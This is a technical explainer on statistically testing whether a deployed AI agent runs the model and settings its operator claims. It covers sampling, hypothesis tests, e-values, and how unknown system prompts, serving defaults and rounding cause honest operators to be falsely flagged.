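# Testing whether an AI agent deviates from its claimed policy when that policy is known only imperfectly

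## What the verifier tests and what it may not know

Companies that sell access to an AI agent usually claim that it runs a certain model under certain settings. The buyer can check this claim only from the agent's outputs. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collected answers from a service and from a trusted copy of the same model, then tested statistically whether the two sets came from the same distribution. Of 31 commercial endpoints (network addresses that take a prompt and return an answer) offering Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, 11 gave answers that differed from those of the weights Meta had released.

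The operator, who runs the agent, chooses the instructions, sampling settings and hardware, and seldom publishes all of them. The verifier, who tests the claim, therefore compares the agent with a version that may itself be slightly wrong, so a difference of this sort doesn't show that anyone broke a promise. Most measurements of how much this matters come from endpoints that answer single prompts. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) present what they call the first identity audit to rely on tool calls, but it examines only one choice of tool at a time.

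### A disputed log

Suppose a shop rents a customer-support agent. The operator says the agent runs on Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, so anyone can download and run a copy. The shop's log contains 100 nearly identical complaints about late parcels, and the agent handed the customer over to a human in ten of them. When the shop runs its own copy of the model at the settings it thinks are normal, the copy does this about four times in a hundred. The shop suspects the operator is using a cheaper model. The operator replies that it never changed the model.

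The case is invented, but real ones resemble it. Moonshot AI, which developed the open-weight model Kimi K2, complained that the model performed inconsistently across vendors and that customers had no easy way to check. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that some of those vendors matched a reference implementation only 61–72% on coarse statistics of tool calling. Either dishonesty or bugs could explain such differences. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how an engineer debugged Kimi K2's tool calling on vLLM, a common piece of serving software, to make it as reliable as on the developer's own service.

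### How the agent arrives at an action

Everything the agent has seen at a given moment makes up its context: the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions, usually hidden from customers), the conversation, any stored memory, and the results of earlier tool calls. The model reads the context as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, the logit. The serving software divides the logits ℓ by a number called the temperature, T, and turns them into probabilities:

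softmax(ℓ/T)ᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ/T)

Lower temperatures concentrate more probability on the top token. Suppose the support agent must choose among three tools, each with a one-token name, and the logits for those tokens are 2, 1 and 0.

| Next token | Logit | Probability at T = 0.7 | Probability at T = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| refund | 2 | 77.1% | 66.5% |
| look up order | 1 | 18.5% | 24.5% |
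| escalate to a human | 0 | 4.4% | 9.0% |

Other settings also change these probabilities. A top-k cutoff drops all but the k highest-scoring tokens. A top-p cutoff keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.9, the agent above would never escalate at T = 1.0, because the other two tokens already hold 91% of the probability. A presence penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the logit of any token that the answer already contains, and a repetition penalty shrinks such logits by a factor. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, found a presence penalty of about 1.5 on a model developer's own endpoint. A penalty of that size on "refund" in the table would cut its probability at T = 1.0 from 66.5% to 30.7% and make "look up order" the most likely choice.

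The software then draws one token at random from what remains, adds it to the context and repeats the cycle until the tokens form a message or a tool call. It also adds the result of any tool call to the context. The output can still vary with the random draw switched off, because computers round their sums and the rounded result depends on the order of addition, which changes with the hardware and how busy it is. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one input on a large Qwen model gave 80 different outputs, even though the software always took the most likely token.

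An agent's policy, π(a | h), is the probability of each action a given the whole history h. For an action of several tokens, it is the product of the token probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, likewise describes a deployed system as a conditional distribution that reflects the model, the decoding rule and the retrieval system together. The operator's claim is about π, so no single output of a sampled policy can refute it. An honest agent at T = 0.7 escalates about one in 23 complaints. A cheaper model substituted for the claimed one mostly produces actions that the claimed model could also have produced. The exception, in principle, is a token that a cutoff rules out, which should never appear. To use this exception, the verifier would have to know the cutoff exactly and trust the rounding near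 it.

### Accusing at a known error rate

The shop can still count escalations and run a hypothesis test. The claim being tested, called the null hypothesis, is that each decision comes from Qwen3.8-27B at T = 0.7, so that a complaint ends in escalation with probability 4.4%. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. For ten escalations in 100 complaints, this is the probability of ten or more, which is 1.3%. The calculation assumes that the complaints are independent and alike, which is not true of real logs. The p-value is not the probability that the operator is honest, which would also depend on how common cheating is.

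Before looking at the log, the verifier fixes a significance level, commonly 5%, and flags the operator if the p-value is at or below it. Here that means flagging at nine or more escalations. An operator who really runs the model at T = 0.7 would be flagged in 3.4% of such logs, which is the test's false accusation rate. The test's power is the probability that it flags an operator who does deviate. If the suspected substitute escalates 15% of the time, the power is 97%.

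The verifier can also assess the log with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observed data under a rival hypothesis divided by their probability under the null. With the 15% substitute as the rival, each escalation multiplies the ratio by 0.15/0.044, about 3.4, and each other decision multiplies it by 0.85/0.956, about 0.89. The ratio for the shop's log is 5.2. Under the null, the expected factor for each decision is exactly 1, which makes the ratio an e-value. *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024) defines an e-value as a non-negative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 under every distribution in the null. Under the null, an e-value reaches 20 with probability at most 5%, so 20 is the threshold for a test at the 5% level.

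By that standard the shop has no case, although its p-value passed. The advantage of the stricter standard is that it doesn't depend on when the experimenter planned to stop. Ramdas and Wang take a record of eight coin tosses with seven heads and test whether the coin is fair. If the experimenter had planned on eight tosses, the p-value is 0.035. If the plan was to stop after five heads in a row, the same tosses give 0.078. The e-value is valid under either plan, provided that the record is complete from the start. This matters in practice because a customer who watches a log grow and complains when it looks bad has no stopping plan.

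### When the null is wrong

A null hypothesis is simple if it contains one exactly specified distribution, such as "Qwen3.8-27B at T = 0.7, with this system prompt, at 16-bit precision". It is composite if it contains several, such as "Qwen3.8-27B at some temperature between 0.3 and 1.0". A test of a composite null has to keep the false accusation rate below the significance level for every distribution in the null, which usually reduces the test's power.

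The shop tested a simple null. Suppose the operator runs exactly the model it named, but at T = 1.0, a setting about which it promised nothing. The escalation rate is then 9.0%, and the nine-or-more rule flags this honest operator in 55% of logs instead of 3.4%. The null was misspecified because it left out the distribution that an honest operator produces, although the arithmetic was correct. A longer log pushes the 55% towards 100%.

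Two measures describe how far the null is from the truth. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For the two temperature columns, it is 10.6 percentage points, on the event "refund". The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of P from Q is the average of log(P/Q) over outcomes drawn from P, so it is the average rate at which evidence for P over Q builds up. If the truth is T = 1.0 and the null is T = 0.7, the KL divergence is 0.035 per decision in natural logarithms, enough for a likelihood ratio to reach 20 after roughly 90 decisions.

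Whether T = 1.0 counts as honest depends on what the operator promised, and researchers set different standards. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, test the null hypothesis that the deployed model behaves identically to the declared one, so compressed weights, an added prompt and a swapped model all count as deviations. Karvonen and colleagues hold the provider to a full specification, including temperature and cutoffs, and excuse only numerical noise. Mei and colleagues excuse undocumented temperatures, cutoffs, penalties, default system prompts and serving software, and accuse the operator only of substitution, which means answering some or all requests with another model. Each choice is defensible, but a flag raised under the strictest null is poor evidence of substitution, the most serious charge. A verifier who wants to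 allege substitution should first write down the honest set, meaning every configuration (system prompt, sampling settings, precision and serving software) that would count as keeping the claim.

### What may be unknown

Some unknowns have only a few possible values, and numerical precision is the clearest example. Operators quantize models, storing the weights with fewer bits to save memory. Only a handful of formats are in common use, so a verifier can run the model in each one and test the agent against all of them. However, two operators who both advertise "4-bit" may be running different builds. *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* (Ferrara, 2026) found that nominal precision understated the real degree of compression by a factor of 3 to 14 in the builds it examined.

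Temperature is continuous, and the verifier has to either fit it from the data or allow for its whole range. If the verifier fits it, the substitute's outputs also go into the fit, so the fitted temperature can hide part of the deviation that the test is meant to detect. For example, if the shop looks only at escalations, a rise from 4% to 9% in its log fits a higher temperature and a different model equally well. The test must also account for the verifier having chosen the temperature after seeing the outputs.

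System prompts, private memory and tool results can contain any text, so the verifier cannot list every possibility for the hidden part of the context. Wang and colleagues observed that a provider's added system prompt can by itself lead text-based tests to accuse an honest provider of substitution. They instead test which tool the model picks, arguing that a changed prompt alters wording far more readily than tool choice. That is plausible for a prompt about tone, but it would fail for the support agent if the operator had added "when in doubt, escalate". Where the verifier can neither list nor fit the unknown, it can ask the operator to disclose more, or agree in advance on a tolerance, meaning how far the agent may differ from the verifier's version of the policy before the verifier accuses.

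The open-ended part is larger for agents. Xie points out that prompts, tool outputs and user feedback all feed into later steps, so the steps depend on one another and a test that treats them as independent draws is not well justified. One unseen tool result early in a conversation can change every later action.

All of this can go wrong at once even when the model stays the same. The opinion piece *Your Business Is Losing Money on AI You Don't Control* (Panin, 2026) recounts that in April 2026 Anthropic attributed complaints about its coding agent Claude Code to a lower default for reasoning effort, a bug that discarded earlier reasoning after idle sessions, and an added instruction to be brief. The effort default belongs on a short list of settings. The lost reasoning and the added instruction are in the part of the context that customers never see.

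### What the verifier may see

Many verifiers get only text. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studies relay and reseller services, which stand between the user and the model and give the user no direct way to check which model answers. A verifier that gets only text needs stored or fresh samples from the claimed policy as a reference. For a closed model, these can come from the developer's official service. Samples of text are hard to compare because there are so many possible texts. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, and two fifty-token answers from the same policy may never match exactly. Gao and colleagues therefore compare answers position by position and count matching tokens. Tool calls are easier to compare because responses can be sorted into a few outcomes. Wang and colleagues typically use four to six, including "no call" and "malformed call", and they note that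 some services return only the call anyway.

A verifier with a copy of the weights can feed the returned text through it and read off the probability of every token, so each answer gets a score rather than just a match or mismatch. Mei and colleagues do this with one answer per prompt. Zhu and colleagues also take one answer per prompt from the service, but rank it among many that they generate locally. Token probabilities depend on the context, so if the verifier's copy isn't given the operator's system prompt, every score is computed for a different input from the one the agent received.

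A verifier has the most access when it holds a full log that includes the random seeds, the numbers from which the software generates its draws. It can then replay the log and predict each token. In experiments by Karvonen and colleagues, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly between provider and verifier, and where they differed there were usually only two or three candidates. A deviating operator can therefore attribute few differences to chance. For an agent, though, the log must also contain the system prompt, the memory and every tool result, because a seed is of little use without the context. The shop can download the weights and has the messages and tool calls, but it lacks everything the operator placed before them in the context.

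## How a slightly wrong reference leads to false accusations

One hidden sentence in a system prompt can change how often an agent takes an action. Suppose another verifier uses a copy of the claimed model as its reference, and the copy hands the case to a human in 10% of decisions. The operator runs the same model, but its prompt also asks the agent to take special care with upset customers, and the agent hands the case over in 12% of decisions. Both sides accept that the operator may word its prompt as it likes, so the operator has kept its claim. The verifier, unaware of the extra sentence, tests whether the handover rate is exactly 10% against the alternative that it is higher.

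### A gap of two percentage points

If the decisions are independent and alike, the share of handovers in n decisions from the reference varies around 10% with a standard deviation of √(0.10 × 0.90/n). A one-sided test at the 5% level flags the operator when the observed share exceeds

0.10 + 1.645 × √(0.09/n)

because a normal variable lands more than 1.645 standard deviations above its mean 5% of the time. For 1,000 decisions the limit is 11.56%. The honest operator's share varies around 12% with a standard deviation of 1.03 points, so it exceeds the limit in 67% of logs. The table gives the probability that the test flags this honest operator, by the same approximation, for other log lengths and significance levels.

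| Decisions in the log | 5% level | 1% level | 0.1% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18% | 6% | 1.3% |
| 1,000 | 67% | 42% | 18% |
| 3,000 | 97% | 89% | 70% |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 99.95% |

The approximation is a little rough for short logs. An exact test on 100 decisions needs a whole number as its threshold, so it flags at 16 or more handovers, and the honest operator reaches that 14% of the time. The difference is negligible for the longer logs.

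Choosing a stricter level does little to prevent false accusations, as the right-hand column shows. Going from 5% to 0.1% moves the limit from 1.645 to 3.09 standard deviations above 10%, which is less than double, while going from 100 decisions to 10,000 makes each standard deviation ten times smaller. The test flags the honest operator half the time once the log reaches about 610 decisions at the 5% level, or about 2,150 at the 0.1% level, so a level fifty times stricter allows only three and a half times as many decisions. To keep the false accusation rate at 5% with 10,000 decisions, the verifier would need a level below one in a quadrillion, and it could work out that level only if it already knew about the 12%.

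A two-point shift is not large for a change of wording. Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025), in *Testing for LLM response differences*, asked Llama-3-8B whether the statistician Ronald Fisher was great, using two wordings that differ chiefly in writing "RA" or "R.A." before his surname. The model said yes 87.0% of the time to one and 94.8% to the other, across 168,700 answers to each, and a standard test for equal rates gave a p-value near zero. Hardly anyone would have thought to list the full stops as a setting. These were yes-or-no answers from a small model, so the result is weak evidence of how large the shift would be for a support agent.

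### Why a longer log makes it worse

Statisticians call a test consistent if, for every fixed distribution outside the null, its power approaches 1 as the sample grows, which is normally desirable. Suppose the null contains only the reference's distribution, P, and an honest operator's outputs follow a distribution Q. If Q differs from P at all, it lies outside the null, and the probability that a consistent test flags the honest operator approaches 1. No test that uses only outputs can distinguish this operator from a dishonest one whose outputs also follow Q, because both produce every possible log with the same probability.

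The same problem also arises with longer lists. If the null contains a hundred configurations and an honest operator uses another whose distribution matches none of them, a test that detects every fixed difference from the list will eventually flag the operator. *Universal Inference* (Wasserman, Ramdas and Balakrishnan, 2020) proves an error bound that holds at any sample size for almost any model, but even this bound requires the true distribution to be in the null, because one step of the proof compares the best fit within the null with the true distribution. Fitting an unknown setting, which a later section covers, therefore helps only if some value of the setting gives the honest operator's distribution.

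The problem is much older than language models. *Model Assessment Tools for a Model False World* (Lindsay and Liu, 2009) quotes the statistician Joseph Berkson, who argued in 1938 that a test of whether real measurements follow a normal curve is bound to reject the curve if there are enough measurements, such as 200,000. He wrote that it is "no test at all" if we know in advance how a large sample will come out.

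Lindsay and Liu turn this complaint into a measurement, the model credibility index, which is the number of observations at which a given test rejects a false model half the time. Their example is the blood pressure of 1,239 women, which looks close to normal on a plot but fails a standard normality test with a p-value of 0.0016. In smaller samples drawn from the same data, the test rejected normality 13% of the time with 100 observations and half the time with 315. The 610 decisions above are the same index for the verifier's reference. For the common tests, the index is inversely proportional to the squared distance between model and truth, so if the honest operator gave the verifier 11% instead of 12%, the verifier could use about 2,400 decisions before the chance of a false accusation reached half.

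They also found that the heights of 2,603 women passed the normality test when recorded to a tenth of a centimetre, but failed it when the same heights were rounded to whole centimetres. A verifier who compares token probabilities computed on different hardware has a similar problem, because a sensitive enough test can detect the differences in rounding.

### How much error a log of a given length allows

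A verifier rarely knows Q, but it may be able to say how far Q could be from P. This is enough for an upper limit on the false accusation rate. Let Pₙ and Qₙ be the distributions of the whole log of n decisions, and let A be the set of logs that the test flags. The test keeps its level under the reference, so Pₙ(A) is at most α. The probability of A under Qₙ can exceed this by at most the total variation distance (TV) between the two distributions. Therefore

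Qₙ(A) ≤ α + TV(Pₙ, Qₙ)

*The conditional permutation test for independence while controlling for confounders* (Berrett, Wang and colleagues, 2018) gives a bound of this kind for tests that compare real data with simulated copies drawn from an estimated distribution. Such a test can examine, for example, whether a gene is related to a disease after accounting for the rest of the genome. The verifier is in much the same position, since it also compares its observations with draws from an approximate model.

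The distance in the bound is for the whole log, and it grows with n. Pinsker's inequality makes the growth visible: TV is at most √(KL/2), where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For independent decisions the divergences add up, which gives

false accusation rate ≤ α + √(n × KL/2)

with KL now measured per decision. For 12% against 10% it is 0.12 × ln(0.12/0.10) + 0.88 × ln(0.88/0.90), or 0.0021 nats (units of natural logarithm). With 100 decisions at the 5% level, the bound is 37%, about twice the 18% in the table. Beyond roughly 860 decisions it exceeds 100% and no longer limits anything.

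By the same formula, a verifier that will accept an increase of δ in its false accusation rate can safely use up to 2δ²/KL decisions. For δ = 5 percentage points and the two-point gap, that is two decisions. To use 1,000 decisions with the same δ, the verifier would need a reference within about 0.1 percentage points of the honest handover rate.

These requirements are stricter than a simple count needs, because the bound covers the worst test anyone could have chosen. For a simple count, a gap of 0.3 points would still keep the rate at about 10%. *Sequential Conditional Independence Testing with Machine Learning Models* (Reyero-Lobo, Meziu and colleagues, 2026) calls worst-case bounds of this sort too pessimistic in practice and derives tighter ones for its own setting. For a verifier, the bound is most useful as a guarantee when the reference is very good, and as a guide to how the number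 of allowed decisions changes with the reference's error. Halving a small error allows about four times as many decisions.

How soon the verifier flags an honest operator also depends on what it measures. If it measures only handovers, only the difference in handovers counts. If it scores the full text of each reply, every token can add to the divergence, and an instruction about upset customers may change the wording of nearly every reply. The verifier could then flag the same honest operator after far fewer replies.

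The first form of the bound still holds when an agent takes many steps that depend on each other, because it applies to the whole log and doesn't assume independence. The divergence is then the sum of per-step divergences, each conditional on the history so far and averaged over the histories the operator produces. An instruction missing from the reference can add to the divergence at every step.

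Rare actions need special care because a small absolute error in their rates can produce a large divergence. Suppose the reference cancels an order once in 100,000 decisions, while the honest operator's prompt mentions cancellation and its agent cancels once in 1,000. The gap is only 0.1 percentage points, but the divergence is 0.0036 nats per decision, more than for the two-point gap in handovers. A single cancellation multiplies a likelihood ratio built on these rates by 100. *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives* (Saha and Ramdas, 2024) caps the factors in the likelihood ratio because one factor close to zero or infinity can ruin the whole product.

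### E-values and sequential tests drift too

E-values let a verifier check the log at any time, but they don't protect against a wrong reference. Each handover multiplies the likelihood ratio of 12% against 10% by 1.2, and each other decision multiplies it by 0.978. The expected factor is 1 under the 10% reference but 1.0044 under the honest operator's 12% rate, so the ratio is not an e-value for the distribution that produced the log. The excess compounds, and after 1,000 decisions the expected ratio is 84.

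A few runs with very high ratios inflate that average, so the logarithm of the ratio is a better guide to a typical log. It grows by an average of 0.0021 per decision, which is again the KL divergence. At that pace the ratio passes 20 after roughly 1,400 decisions, though individual logs vary a lot and about 45% pass 20 within the first 1,000. The verifier would then have what looks like strong evidence against an operator who did nothing wrong. Saha and Ramdas explain that a test whose evidence grows at a positive rate eventually crosses any finite threshold. They rightly list this as an advantage when the distribution in question is a real deviation. Raising the threshold from 20 to 1,000, the counterpart of the 0.1% level, delays the average crossing to about 3,300 decisions.

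*False discovery rate control with e-values* (2020) argues that e-values are typically more robust than p-values when the model is wrong, because building them doesn't require fine detail about the tails of a distribution. The example gives this some support, since 45% is lower than the 67% for the fixed test of 1,000 decisions. But much of the gain comes from the e-value being slower to reject anything, and the error here is in the handover rate itself rather than in the tails. By 10,000 decisions, the ratio has passed 20 in over 99% of honest logs.

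An error in the rival hypothesis is far less serious than an error in the reference, which can lead a verifier to accuse an honest operator. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) simulates testing whether a coin is fair against the rival hypothesis that it lands heads 80% of the time, when it actually does so 55% of the time. The evidence increasingly favours fairness, so the test misses the bias. But the wrong rival doesn't make the test flag a fair coin more often than it should. A verifier who guesses the wrong substitute policy likewise loses power to detect the substitution.

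### Why the fault stays hidden

With 100 decisions, the test passes the honest operator 82% of the time. A verifier who tests a few cooperative operators on logs of that length may see only one or two flags and attribute them to chance. If they then apply the test to 10,000 decisions, they can't use the short-log results to predict how often it will flag honest operators. Pooling a hundred short logs from the same operator has the same effect as collecting one long log.

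A pilot on the verifier's own copy can't reveal the fault either. The copy hands over 10% of cases, which matches the null, so the test flags about 5% of pilot logs however long they are. The pilot checks the code and the arithmetic, but not whether the copy behaves like the operator's agent, because the extra sentence is missing from the pilot too. Acharyya and colleagues ran both comparisons. The p-values looked as they should when they tested the first wording against itself, and the problem appeared only when they tested the second wording. The same pattern appears in real services. In *API-TAIL*, a test calibrated on local copies without penalty settings flagged the model developer's own endpoint in 26.9% of audits.

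Running the copy more times can increase the rate of false accusations. If the verifier estimates the 10% rate from 1,000 runs of the copy and compares it with 1,000 of the operator's decisions, accounting for chance in both samples, it flags the honest operator about 41% of the time. As the verifier adds runs, its estimate of the reference rate becomes more precise, and the false accusation rate rises towards the 67% in the table.

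### Telling it apart from chance and repeated looks

Even with a perfect reference, a test at the 5% level flags some honest operators by chance. Testing a second, independent log clears most of them, because each has only a 5% chance of being flagged again. But with the two-point error in the reference and logs of 1,000 decisions, an honest operator's second log is flagged 67% of the time. Repeating the test with the same reference will usually repeat the false accusation, even if a colleague runs it.

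Repeated testing is a separate source of false accusations. Suppose the verifier tests 100 new decisions every month at the 5% level. An operator that matches the reference exactly would have a 46% chance of being flagged at least once in a year. The verifier can bring that chance below 5% by dividing the 5% among the twelve tests, but the operator at 12% would still have about a one-in-three chance of being flagged during the year.

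E-values also solve the problem of repeated looks when the null is right. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* reports 10,000 simulated runs with a fair coin in which the experimenter checked after every toss, up to 500, and stopped as soon as the likelihood ratio reached 20. The experimenter falsely rejected the null in 4.2% of runs, compared with 22.5% when using a ratio based on maximum likelihood, which isn't an e-value. Grünwald, Henzi and Lardy (2022) prove in *Anytime-Valid Tests of Conditional Independence Under Model-X* that the guarantee holds however the experimenter chooses when to look, but they assume that the null includes the true distribution.

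Particle physicists have long distinguished this kind of error from chance. They compare collider data with simulations they know are slightly off, and they account for the possible mismatch as systematic uncertainty. *Testing Imprecise Hypotheses* (Kania, Manole and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to explain why rejecting an imperfect null shows only a discrepancy between model and data, not necessarily a discovery. The verifier needs a similar allowance, either by adding configurations to the null or by tolerating a stated distance from the reference. In both cases it has to find out how much honest operators differ, which it can't learn by collecting more decisions from the accused operator.

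## Listing the honest configurations and measuring how much they differ

The verifier first has to decide which operators count as honest, whether it adds configurations to the null or tolerates a stated distance. Many configurations fit the claim "the agent runs on Qwen3.8-27B". The shop with the disputed log would surely let the operator write its own system prompt, since a support agent needs one. The shop might object if the operator had compressed the weights from 16 bits to 4 or set a repetition penalty.

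### What the operator promised

Compression is the most contentious of these choices because it saves the operator money and can make the answers worse. Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026), in *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference*, cite earlier measurements in which models with 8-bit or 4-bit integer weights scored 2–8 percentage points below their full-precision versions. *Hardware and Software Platform Inference* mentions reports that providers alter models slightly, often to run them on cheaper hardware. A buyer could reasonably call a 4-bit build a different product, but if the operator's price list says "4-bit", the build is consistent with the claim. Testing the outputs can't determine whether the claim allows a 4-bit build, so the verifier has to check the contract, the price list or the documentation.

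Often those documents don't cover the point. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) used a prompt format for one Qwen model that opens with a system message telling the model that it is Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud, and a helpful assistant. An operator might keep such a message, replace it or drop it, and few customers would have a view on which is right. The verifier needs a rule for these gaps, and a sensible one is to count any default of the developer's release or of common serving software as honest, including default system prompts and penalties. Weight precision matters enough that the parties should specify it separately.

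Bugs are harder to classify. *Ekka* is an automated debugging system for bugs in serving software that make a model's answers worse without causing a crash or warning. An operator with such a bug still runs the model it named, so its system belongs in the honest set when the verifier is testing for model substitution, but not when the verifier is testing whether the agent performs as well as advertised. A verifier testing for both needs a separate honest set for each.

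The verifier should fix the set of honest configurations before looking at the data, because anyone who edits it after seeing the log can choose the verdict. For example, the shop's ten escalations in 100 complaints have a p-value of 1.3% if only T = 0.7 counts as honest, but 41% at T = 1.0.

### The same model under 26 overrides

In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how settings like these affect a test's results when the model stays the same. Their test uses simple questions with a short list of possible answers, such as picking a letter, a number or a colour. When asked for a random number, models favour certain ones, and the favourites differ between models. The verifier asks a trusted copy of the model each of five questions 1,000 times and records how often each answer comes back, counting malformed answers separately. To audit a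 suspect service, the verifier then asks it the same questions 50 times each, for a total of 250 requests.

For each question, Pearson's chi-squared test compares the two sets of counts. It adds up (observed − expected)²/expected over all the answers, where the expected counts assume that both services share one distribution, and converts the total into a p-value pⱼ. The Cauchy combination test then merges the five p-values:

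S = (1/5) Σⱼ tan[π(½ − pⱼ)]

p = ½ − arctan(S)/π

A p-value of ½ adds nothing to S, while a very small one adds a lot. If four questions give 0.5 and the fifth gives 0.001, the combined p-value is 0.005. This helps catch a substitute that differs from the claimed model on only one question, but a harmless setting that disturbs the answers to one question can also get an operator flagged.

The test detects real substitution well. For the four claimed models the researchers examined most closely, it decided correctly in over 99.5% of audits of this size, averaged over honest service and 15 possible substitutes.

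They then kept the right model but overrode its configuration, running 100 audits for each combination of model and override. They tested GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek Flash with all 26 overrides, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol with only the 13 that don't change temperature or top-p. With no override, about 95% of audits should clear the service.

| Group | Overrides | Share of audits that cleared the service |
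|---|---|---|
| Minor (11) | Neutral or "helpful assistant" system prompt; temperature 0.8–1.2; top-p 0.7–1.0; output limit of 16 or 32 tokens | Claude: 69% or more. The other three: low under some overrides |
| Moderate (4) | Instructions to answer directly, in lower case, in JSON, or with equal chances for all options | DeepSeek: 0–1%. Claude and GLM: wide variation |
| Large (11) | A persona; a long neutral context; instructions to favour the first, middle or last option; temperature 0–0.2; top-p 0.1–0.2; a long context with low temperature | GPT: 0%. GLM: 0–6%. Claude and DeepSeek: mostly 0%, but 100% under some overrides |

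A test with a nominal error rate of 5% flagged an honest Claude service in 31% of audits when the only change was a bland system prompt or a shorter output limit. It flagged DeepSeek in 99–100% of audits under each of the moderate instructions.

Some of the large overrides are not a fair test. An instruction to always choose the first option changes the very behavior the questions measure, and no support agent would have it in its prompt. The formatting instructions are more realistic, and they got DeepSeek flagged almost every time. The severity labels are a poor guide to any single case, since Claude and DeepSeek each passed every audit under some large overrides. In DeepSeek's case, the service may have ignored the setting, because the decoding values applied only where a service supported them. A verifier therefore can't use these percentages for another model or another set of questions,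 and has to measure its own.

Miao and colleagues say that the test can't show why two services differ. They offer a second step that compares the flagged answers with stored answers from other models and picks the closest match. In simulations with ten answers per question, it identified the right substitute 99.9% of the time, but those simulations assume that one of the other models produced the answers. If the service is honest but has an unusual prompt, this step will still pick another model as the substitute. The verifier can reduce that risk by adding the claimed model, under several prompts, to the candidates.

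### Defaults in the serving software

An operator knows which overrides it chose, but may never notice changes that come with the serving software. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five models on five serving engines, and on Hugging Face's transformers library as a reference. They kept the weights, prompts and GPU fixed and used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. The same model's score still varied by up to 16.6 percentage points. A small DeepSeek reasoning model solved 78.5% of a set of school maths problems on the reference and 61.9% on Ollama, a popular engine for running models locally.

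They traced the largest gaps to two Ollama defaults. Ollama inserted an extra marker at the start of the prompt, even though the researchers had supplied the complete prompt, and removing the marker raised the DeepSeek model's score by 7.4 points. Switching off Ollama's repetition penalty of 1.1 raised the score by 11.7 points. The two gains add up to more than the whole gap, so their effects overlap and a verifier can't sum them. Neither default changed Qwen3 4B's maths score.

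Smaller differences remained after the researchers aligned the prompts and defaults. Changing how an engine caches prompts or breaks exact ties moved scores by up to 3.5 points on a set of 198 science questions, a net change of seven answers. None of these changes consistently raised or lowered scores.

Masoudian and colleagues also studied default settings, using five frameworks and three models of about one billion parameters. One of the frameworks was a thin wrapper around the same loaded model that served as their baseline. Under greedy decoding, none of 33 comparisons between the wrapper and the baseline showed a significant difference, but 19 of the 33 did when each used its own default settings. Across all the frameworks, they attribute roughly 39% of the variability a user sees without changing any settings to the framework itself, and the rest to default settings and sampling noise.

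Defaults are a manageable unknown because someone can look up their values. It is harder to know which software to check. Pape and colleagues counted 200 inference engines and services, and all 51 managed platforms among them were proprietary.

### Rounding and near-ties

Once the defaults match, the remaining differences come mostly from rounding. BF16, a common 16-bit number format for serving models, keeps 7 binary digits after the leading one, so the next number it can store above 1 is about 1.0078. Yuan and colleagues give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, the total of 1.0043 rounds up to 1.0078. If it adds 1 to either of them first, both small numbers are rounded away and the result is 1. The order of addition depends on the type and number of GPUs and on how many requests the server processes together. FP16, the other common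 16-bit format, keeps 10 digits and FP32 keeps 23, so their rounding errors are smaller.

These errors rarely matter unless two tokens are almost tied for first place. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, give the exact condition. Let z(v) be the logit of token v in one configuration, Δz(v) the change in that logit when the configuration changes, and v₁ the original top token. Leaving exact ties aside, the top token changes if and only if some other token v satisfies

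Δz(v) − Δz(v₁) > z(v₁) − z(v)

To overtake the leading token, the rival token has to gain more on it than the original gap between them. Greedy decoding then adds the new token to the context, which can change all the text after it.

Changing the hardware, batch size or number format often changes the text a model produces. Yuan and colleagues ran a DeepSeek reasoning model with greedy decoding on 500 maths problems, using 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size (the number of requests processed together). In the BF16 number format, over 90% of the problems gave different texts across the 12 combinations, compared with 2.2% in FP32. Du and colleagues kept the GPU fixed and switched between BF16 and FP16, which changed the text for 49–100% of prompts, depending on the model and task. Repeated runs within one format were identical, which suggests that the format caused the differences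 rather than random variation on the GPU.

*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compared three types of Nvidia GPU. In BF16, greedy decoding produced different texts on at least two of the three for 31–100% of problems. On a single GPU, up to 25% of texts differed between runs because the server had grouped the requests differently. In FP32, texts differed between GPU types for at most about 0.5% of problems.

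They also found that the date could distort their comparison of GPUs, because the standard prompt format for Llama 3.2 inserts it into the system prompt. When their runs spanned two calendar days, the measured difference between GPUs rose by as much as 37.6 percentage points on tests that should have shown no difference.

### Different texts, similar distributions

An audit may still work even if a new GPU changes most of the answers, because these changes come mostly from greedy decoding, which turns a tiny shift in probability into a different choice of token.

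Cooper and colleagues found that the top token typically led the runner-up by between 4 and 19 nats, depending on the model, while a change of GPU typically moved that lead by 0.063 nats. Only about 1% of tokens had a lead below 0.1 nats. Their figures imply that a flip occurs at roughly two to five tokens in a thousand. At 0.3% per token, a greedy answer of 300 tokens has a 59% chance of changing somewhere (1 − 0.997³⁰⁰), and an answer of 1,000 tokens has a 95% chance.

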